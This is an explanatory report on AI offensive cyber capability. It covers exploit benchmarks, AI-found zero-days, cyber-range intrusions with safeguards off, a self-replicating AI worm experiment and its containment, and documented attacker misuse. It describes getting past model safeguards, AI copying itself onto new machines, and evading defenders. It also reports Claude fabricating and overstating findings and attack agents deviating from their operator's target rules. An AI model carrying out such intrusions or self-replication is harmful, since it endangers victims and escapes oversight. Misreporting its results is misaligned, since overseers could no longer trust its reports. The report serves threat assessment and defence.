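Rebuilding a test stops models from relying on memorised answers until a new model trains on data that include the new answers. OpenAI's rebuilt test will therefore need replacing soon. It also covers just 20 flaws in one program, and outsiders cannot run it because OpenAI keeps it internal. SRE-Bench avoids memorised answers by using privately written programs that never appeared online. Models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, a useful skill for finding flaws in commercial software. Astra solved 88.0% of those tasks at the first attempt, and Sol solved 55.9%.

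Some tests also run with defences turned off, and using new flaws doesn't fix that. ExploitGym's main results come from software with its standard protections off. Astra found one of its flaws in FrontierCyber in a browser whose sandbox Irregular had disabled, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's browser experiment suggests that leaving defences out matters less than it used to, since Astra overcame such protections in 12 hours. But that experiment covered only one browser, and in the larger sample from May, defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits.

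Test scores can overstate or understate the threat, depending on how much time and money the testers allow. A company testing its own model can spend more on each flaw than most criminals would, while a strict limit can keep a model from showing all it can do. With six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks and showed no clear plateau. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of its total within the first 30 minutes. A two-hour test therefore understates the gap between the two models. For a threat model, the cost of each success is more useful than a success rate. Irregular estimates that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text.

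A test can also hide progress when it is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, so they hardly showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. In April, Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for its model. ExploitBench solved that problem in May but was saturated by September. OpenAI has retired two older cybersecurity tests because of saturation.

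Some errors make AI look weaker than it is. Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's tasks can be solved, because many of the flaws have no known working exploit. A score of 42.4% might therefore be closer to the highest possible score than it seems. The benchmark also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, so it doesn't directly test AI on the devices most people use.

Almost all of these figures come from models with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary filters and the standard instructions, it produced no exploits. The scores measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards or had a similar model without any.

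### Zero-days in real software

Finding a zero-day in real software is the best evidence that an AI is not relying on memorised answers, because the flaw has not been published. Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by its AI laboratory DeepMind and its flaw-hunting team Project Zero, was one of the first to find one. In late 2024 Google announced what it believed was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software, as ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported. Google limited the claim to this type of flaw because other AI tools had already found other types.

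In 2025 Google's AI tool Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, that until then only attackers had known about. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that Google found the flaw before attackers could use it, and SecurityWeek reports that SQLite's developers released a fix in late June. Google used intelligence about the planned attack to guide the search, so the AI did not find the flaw alone.

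That August, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found 20 more flaws in open-source software (Techzine, *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*). A Google spokesperson told Dataconomy (2025) that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert had checked each one before Google reported it. Google kept the details secret at first to give developers time to prepare fixes.

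Google's recent figures for Chrome are far larger. *Stronger with every update* (2026) says Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One bug that its AI found had been in the code for more than 13 years. By late July, the total for the year had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek. These bugs were real and have been fixed, so they are stronger evidence than a list of suspected bugs. Google attributes the surge to AI, but the totals also include bugs found by outside researchers and by older methods. Many security bugs would also never lead to a working exploit.

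Smaller companies have also used AI to find flaws. On 27 January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve zero-days in a single security release. An AI system from the company AISLE had found all twelve. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, agreed with AISLE that this is an example of successful AI security research. Experts had studied OpenSSL closely for years, so twelve accepted findings there are stronger evidence of AI's ability than hundreds in a neglected program.

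Astra's zero-days are harder to assess. Besides the two from the rebuilt test and those in the hardened browser and operating system, Astra discovered flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone, according to Irregular. In another of OpenAI's internal tests, with 22 targets similar to software OpenAI uses, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. OpenAI and Irregular are responsibly reporting their finds to the software's makers and withholding details that could help attackers, so outsiders have no count of fixes to check.

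### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

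Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview and its other Claude models to search open-source software. The figures below come from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) and cover the year up to 2 November.

| What happened | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the developers | 5,087 |
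| The developers released a fix | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, a very good rate for an automated tool. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 findings, because the firms have reviewed only about a sixth of them and Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding may also be a duplicate, or a real bug that the developers are unlikely to fix. The November update lowered some totals after Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates.

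A "reported" flaw may also be unconfirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to developers without an outside review, sometimes at the developers' request. The severity ratings need checking too. As of May, the reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but agreed on the severity of only 1,094.

Only 12% of the reported flaws have a fix. In May, the share was 14% (75 of 530) when Anthropic counted only the more serious flaws. Anthropic said then that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that the developers, often volunteers, had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked it to slow down. The age of the reports explains less now, because developers normally get 90 days before details become public. The developers' workload fits the evidence better, since Mozilla and Google,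 which have paid staff, fixed hundreds of bugs in their own browsers over the same months.

The low number of fixes made some specialists suspicious. In June, VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, found 27 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public list, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

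The first two complaints are now weaker. Anthropic has since published details of many fixed flaws, and for the others it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered it. But outsiders cannot yet judge most of the findings themselves.

Schneier may well be right about how models compare at finding flaws, because the clearest evidence for Mythos Preview's lead concerns exploiting them. Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench requires a model to find its assigned flaw. AISLE's results in OpenSSL came before Mythos Preview was available, and Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. On the other side, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But that compares two Anthropic models, and Mozilla may have searched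 harder the second time.

For an attacker who works from patches, as exploit_agent does, an advantage in writing exploits may matter more than one in finding flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) consider n-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. Their team at Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox, among other software. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, which used to take weeks.

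## Can AI carry an attack through a network and spread by itself?

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or computer, but the data they want is often elsewhere on the network. To steal it, they have to learn what else is on the network, collect passwords, move between machines and copy the data out. By December 2026, the best AI models could do all of this without human help in a simulated company network with strong security settings but no active defenders. Researchers had also built a worm, run by a small open-weight model, that spread through most of a much less secure laboratory network.

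### Why a whole intrusion is harder

A full operation may take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Length is only part of the difficulty. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors.

The chances of success at each step multiply, as in Murray and colleagues' model. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps has a 19% chance of completing the attack. At 98% per step, the chance rises to 52%. This calculation is too pessimistic, because an agent can often retry a failed step or find a way round it. A model's ability to recover may therefore matter as much as its error rate.

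The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested them on separate hacking tasks and on a simulated attack on a company. Six of the hacking tasks would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of these six every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. But GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

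AISI ran that attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Testers give an agent a starting point and a goal, then record how far it gets. AISI had first used public capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles with a hidden flag like those in ExploitGym. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

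### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The 20-hour attack takes place on a range called The Last Ones, where the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the range's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can also score an attack that stops partway.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, so most of them probably ended well short of the last step. Some might have succeeded with more computing, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of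 text that models read and write) and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

The model could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

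AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI pointed out that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release, so a single test before launch can soon be out of date.

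Both ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because the agent already has access, the network is small and weakly defended, and nobody responds to the attack. In April, AISI also noted that a model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and planned harder ranges to test this.

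### Zero Energy

One of those harder ranges, Zero Energy, was beaten in its first test. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

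The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model can succeed only by finding a path that the designers overlooked.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
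| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because neither model had a failed attempt, the medians are also roughly the cost per success, which a ransomware gang could easily afford.

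Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described agents that lost track of their work and could not recover from simple errors. The two Astra models had largely overcome those weaknesses, at least on this network.

The attack was easier because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no active defenders were present, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not mean anyone with the public version can break into a real company.

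The setup error is the hardest of these to judge. If Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the access did not make the range easy, but they don't show whether either Astra model would have succeeded without it. As with the exploit benchmarks, the absence of safeguards in the test matters less for an attacker who can bypass them. Safeguards also don't protect against accidents in testing, because developers and evaluators routinely turn them off to measure what a model can do.

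GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so one oversight by its designers could have helped the model every time. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

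AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. The results also fill a gap in OpenAI's own evidence, which mostly concerned single programs. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the Critical threshold's criterion about novel attacks on hardened targets, but the models started inside the network with too much access.

The NCSC responded on the day of the report with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation, not only those that expect attacks from states.

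### When does an attack become a worm?

An intruder on a range can stop once it has the data. A worm also has to install a working copy of itself, and the copy has to be able to do the same. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The same idea works for a worm:

new copies per copy = machines attacked × chance of success on each

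The worm keeps growing only if each copy infects more than one new machine on average. If each attack has a 33% chance of success, each copy has to attack more than three machines on average. If the chance is 6%, it has to attack at least 17. A worm can therefore spread even when most of its attacks fail, if it has enough targets and nobody removes the copies first.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an AI agent broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine and started a working AI model there with the same instructions. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, ran the tests.

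| Model that carried out the attack | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

The smaller of the two Qwen models did as well as GPT-5.4, although it ran on a single graphics processor (GPU). The 81% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 overstates how well the attack would keep spreading, because Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model on the victim's machine rather than a copy of itself. From the second machine onwards, Qwen would carry out the attack, so the success rate would be closer to Qwen's. Air and colleagues did show that a copy can repeat the process against a new target.

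### The worm of June 2026

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released an AI-driven worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, with no human help after the start.

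Earlier work used the term "AI worm" for text that spreads from one AI email assistant to another, where the AI systems are the victims. In the Toronto experiment, an AI model instead chose how to attack ordinary computers.

| What the worm achieved | Machines, on average | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator-level control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

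Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of identified flaws that it exploited (23.1 divided by 31.3). The worm exploited 70% of the network. The difference doesn't affect the main finding.

The worm's attempts to exploit a machine worked 44% of the time, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than the wrong choice of approach. The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, five attempts per machine would take over about 94% of the network. The worm reached only 70% in a week, so some machines must have withstood repeated attempts. Retrying helps a weak model only with flaws it is capable of exploiting.

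The model in this experiment was already behind the best ones when the results came out, and better models will probably write fewer faulty attacks. In this respect, the experiment probably underestimates what a worm could do by late 2026.

The researchers also tested three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install a fix, and a worm that can use new information within days of its publication would leave defenders much less time. For two of the three flaws, however, the model had access to public exploit instructions. Following instructions is easier than working out an exploit from a patch, as Google says exploit_agent does.

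The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines. WannaCry hit most of its victims in less time. Infections grew at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, whereas a worm with plenty of targets normally speeds up at first because every new copy also looks for victims. The small network may partly explain this, since the copies soon had few machines left to attack, so the experiment cannot show how fast such a worm would spread on the internet. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to speed up such worms, but for now the slow spread gives defenders time they did not have with WannaCry.

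The network also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or other active protection. The researchers acknowledge these limitations but argue that they affect how mature the prototype is, not whether this kind of threat is real. That is fair for the basic mechanism, since the worm chose its own attacks and copied itself for up to seven generations. But the experiment does not show that the worm could keep spreading in a network where most machines are patched. If only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could exploit, each copy would have to examine about ten times as many machines to produce the same number of new copies.

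*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Guan's team chose not to make the worm stealthy, and it left recognisable traces. Patching, isolating infected machines, dividing a network into separate parts and cancelling stolen passwords would all still interrupt its spread, according to the paper. But the paper also warns that a widely distributed worm could keep running after its creator lost control of it or was arrested.

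No AI company could have stopped this worm by closing an account, because the model ran on hardware inside the experiment.

### Keeping a prototype in the laboratory

An experiment like this could become a case of careless deployment. The worm changed its own code several times after a failed attempt, so Guan and colleagues could not rely on any restriction inside the machines it controlled. They placed their barriers outside its reach, blocked outgoing traffic and monitored the barriers continuously. They recommend that independent reviewers check the containment in such experiments separately from the scientific results.

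They also informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing. They kept the code private and withheld technical details, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment. The team is working with the university on a way to give vetted researchers access.

A prototype can cause trouble without spreading. ESET, for example, mistook New York University's PromptLock for real malware. The mistake is understandable, because analysts can learn from a file what a program is designed to do, but usually not who wrote it or whether anyone has used it.

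The New York prototype is evidence that AI-run ransomware is feasible, but it provides no evidence of how often criminals use such software or whether it would get past a company's defences. It also provides less evidence about spreading than the Toronto worm does, because it was built to demonstrate an attack, not movement from one network to the next.

### Would an alert defender stop it?

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important gap in the evidence from ranges and prototypes. Suppose each of an intruder's 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then shuts the attack down. Even an intruder who never makes a technical mistake would finish only 19% of the time. Each retry adds another chance of being noticed, so the persistence that helped the Toronto worm in an unguarded network could get it caught if defenders were watching.

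Irregular's tests suggest that AI has improved less at hiding than at breaking in. On short tasks in evading defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Given their similar evasion scores, stealth probably does not explain why Astra completed Zero Energy in every finished run and Sol never did. Short tasks are an imperfect guide to a long attack, as AISI's results show, but these figures give no reason to think that Astra would do as well against people who were looking for it.

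How reassuring this is depends on the victim. A large bank may have staff who watch its network all night and can disconnect a machine within minutes. Many small companies have no such staff, so a range without defenders is a fairly realistic model of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to finish overnight, between one working day and the next.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. AISI announced similar plans in April, including ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. Zero Energy added the stronger security settings but not the defenders. A test with both would be more informative than another undefended range, particularly if it recorded how long the defenders took to notice the attack.

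### Real networks

Real networks are not always harder to attack than simulated ones. AISI and SpecterOps spent months securing the simulated network Zero Energy, which is more attention than many companies ever give their own systems. Real networks contain forgotten machines and old passwords, and sometimes the remains of earlier break-ins. RAND observed one AI model building on another model's progress in the same system, which saved time and money.

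Guan and colleagues also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a comparison of AI agents with professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. On an organisation's live network, an agent called ARTEMIS did better than nine of the ten professionals. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not copy itself, so the comparison supports the results on intrusion more than those on worms.

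Real networks also vary far more than a handful of test ranges can represent. A model that handles Windows office networks well may struggle in a factory, where an unfamiliar command could stop the machinery and alert engineers. The Toronto worm had more difficulty with some Windows machines and websites than with common Linux services. Success rates from one simulated company are therefore a poor basis for estimating losses across an economy, although they show that such attacks are possible.

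### Who supplies the computing power?

A conventional worm such as WannaCry is a small program that can run on almost any computer it infects. An AI worm also needs a model, and even the "small" model in the Toronto experiment needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Guan and colleagues say that companies and cloud providers have installed millions of suitable GPUs. They also designed the worm so that copies on ordinary machines could use a model running on an infected machine with a GPU. They therefore conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

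The main experiment did not fully test that conclusion, because the worm never had to run on computing power it had captured. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, but the researchers supplied all the model's computing power from a shared pool in the laboratory so that they could run several experiments at once. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up its own model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. This shows that a worm can take over GPUs and use them to spread, but not that it could find them quickly enough to supply all its copies as it grew. The researchers note that their spreading times may be too optimistic for an attacker who starts with a single GPU machine.

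The shortage would be more severe for a worm like the one Air and colleagues tested, in which every copy runs its own model. If one machine in 100 could run the model and the attack worked on a third of those machines, each copy would have to reach about 300 machines to replace itself. A university's computing centre might have enough suitable targets, but a hospital or a small firm probably would not. Owners also tend to notice when somebody else is using their GPUs, because the chips are expensive.

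## What have attackers been seen doing with AI?

In the main publicly documented attacks, the AI model ran on the attackers' machines or on an AI company's servers, and only its commands reached the victims. None of these attacks used a worm that carried its own model. Over about a year, the documented cases went from a campaign in which people approved the break-ins to a system that launched them without human approval. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI developers and security companies, which differ in how much of the attacks they could see.

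### GTG-1002: people at the decision points

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its models. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

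People chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by intelligence value. At its peak it performed several operations per second. Anthropic treats this pace as proof that the model was carrying out the attack itself and not just advising a person.

A person had to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

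Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company says it based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it did not publish the calculation. Critics who pointed to these human decisions fairly disputed Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention". Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much people decided, since an operator who spends ten minutes approving an exploit does very little of the work but decides whether the break-in happens. The estimate still matters because it suggests that the attackers' staff spent little time on each target.

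Outsiders had little to check the report against, because Anthropic named no victims and listed none of the internet addresses or files that other security companies could have looked for in their own records. Its next big report on misuse, a year after the campaign, included such lists.

Claude also made things up and often overstated its findings. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators also have to check Claude's claims, because it wrote much of the campaign's documentation. Some of the successes it recorded may never have happened, so the handful of break-ins that Anthropic confirmed is a better measure of the harm than Claude's notes.

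GTG-1002 used AI at the highest of the three degrees of involvement, in which the model chooses the steps, although people could still veto the most important ones. The group used almost no new malware. It relied on ordinary open-source security tools and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude.

### A zero-day that AI probably wrote

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use the exploit together against many victims. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google warned the tool's developers and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. There are no confirmed victims. SC Media noted that Google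 did not name the criminals or the tool.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the model was its own Gemini. Google's evidence was mostly the exploit's style. The code contained far more explanatory notes than a criminal would need and was laid out like a textbook example. It also included an invented severity score, a rating that specialists give a flaw after it becomes public.

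The exploit's style is good evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could find a flaw and then ask a model to write the exploit. Google also points to the type of flaw, an exception the developers had built in that contradicted their own security rule. Older testing tools mostly look for crashes and tend to miss such contradictions, while language models are fairly good at spotting them. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, though people find flaws of this type too.

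This case belongs with FunkSec at the lowest level of autonomy. The exploit was an ordinary script with no AI in it, and a person would have had to run it. A zero-day is evidence of skill in whoever found it, but not of how much a model decides during an attack. Google's May report describes other uses of AI at this level. Two programs that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of AI-written filler code. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

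### PROMPTSPY

The same report analyses PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones that ESET had identified earlier. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which returns taps and swipes to achieve a given goal. The program then performs them. Earlier reports had described only one such goal, which was to keep the program running. Google found that the attackers could supply others, so it believes they designed PROMPTSPY for several kinds of task.

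Like PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTSPY queries a model while it runs, but PROMPTSPY's model makes more decisions. Those decisions still concern only one phone that the attackers already control. It does not look for new victims or work out how to break into their devices.

As with PROMPTFLUX, Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY. It said it had found no app containing the malware in its official store. It did not say how many phones were infected, so the confirmed harm is unknown.

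### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is software that organisations, many of them schools, use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its developer issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to build an exploit for the same flaws.

GreyNoise, a security company that places sensors around the internet to attract attacks, had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since early July, so it could time the campaign almost to the second.

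| Time since the attacker began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just under 4 hours | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| About 6 hours | Full control of that victim's network |
| About 18 hours | Start of the mass campaign, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds |
| About 19 hours | 78 organisations breached |
| About 49 hours | Last observed break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers in 48 countries |

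GreyNoise traced the 440 servers to 395 named organisations, and could not identify the owners of some others. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 servers but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. In at least one case, a commercial firewall stopped the attack. The attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in, so the 12 do not give a true success rate. GreyNoise did not know whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

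The 26 seconds are weak evidence about AI, because an ordinary program can run a working exploit against many machines in parallel, as WannaCry did in 2017 without any AI. The four hours before the first break-in are more informative, because that is when the attacker needed expertise. The date also matters, because a company that patches half of its remaining machines every week still has about two-thirds of them exposed four days after a patch. Defenders were just as quick. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that researchers, including some at the security firm Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of the announcement.

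A second company found the same server by a different route. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how its analysts stopped an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it back and found that the attacker had left a directory of files open to the internet. The files included progress notes written from the point of view of an AI assistant, which mention a user who requested work and interrupted a long scan. The files also show that the system was persistent. One file sorts 291 failed targets by cause, so that the next round could treat them differently. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that the AI mainly reduced the human effort and that the techniques were familiar.

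The model therefore chose many of the steps while a person supervised, which puts the campaign at the same level as GTG-1002. The attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, an OpenAI programming tool, so the safeguards on OpenAI's own models did not apply.

The agents also seem to have broken their operator's rules. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to leave alone, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise counted 20 breached servers in eight of them and could not explain why the agents had deviated. Blackpoint's files contain a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new target lists. These four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so the attacker may have noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

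Other reports from 2026 describe similarly fast attacks in less detail. CyberInsider reported Google's finding that a financially motivated attacker had used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers seven incidents, including a campaign in Taiwan that stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days and JADEPUFFER, an automated extortion operation against databases.

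### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers in five of its hacking cases divided the work with a model in different ways.

| Attacker | What the AI did | What people did | Harm that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | Researched targets, ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and adjusted the system | More than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority, and emails from at least eight organisations |
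| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Explored victims' systems and extracted data, with nearly all the work left to agents in one case | Set general goals and demanded payment | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group | Searched for zero-days, scouted government networks and collected public documents | Developed the system and carried out some break-ins by hand | Student data from an education company, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
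| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested and attacked websites without supervision | Set the targets and sought payment | About 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, and an AI vendor's access keys |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, and helped to build exploits and a search engine for stolen data | Chose political targets and published personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

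All five cases go beyond malware that a person wrote with AI help. Anthropic puts parts of the ShinyHunters, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 operations at the most autonomous end, where agents worked on several victims for hours or days with little human input. GTG-20006 was more mixed, because a person made each targeting decision but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved.

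Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously were not reliably more harmful. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Attackers also made the decisions they cared about most themselves, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it.

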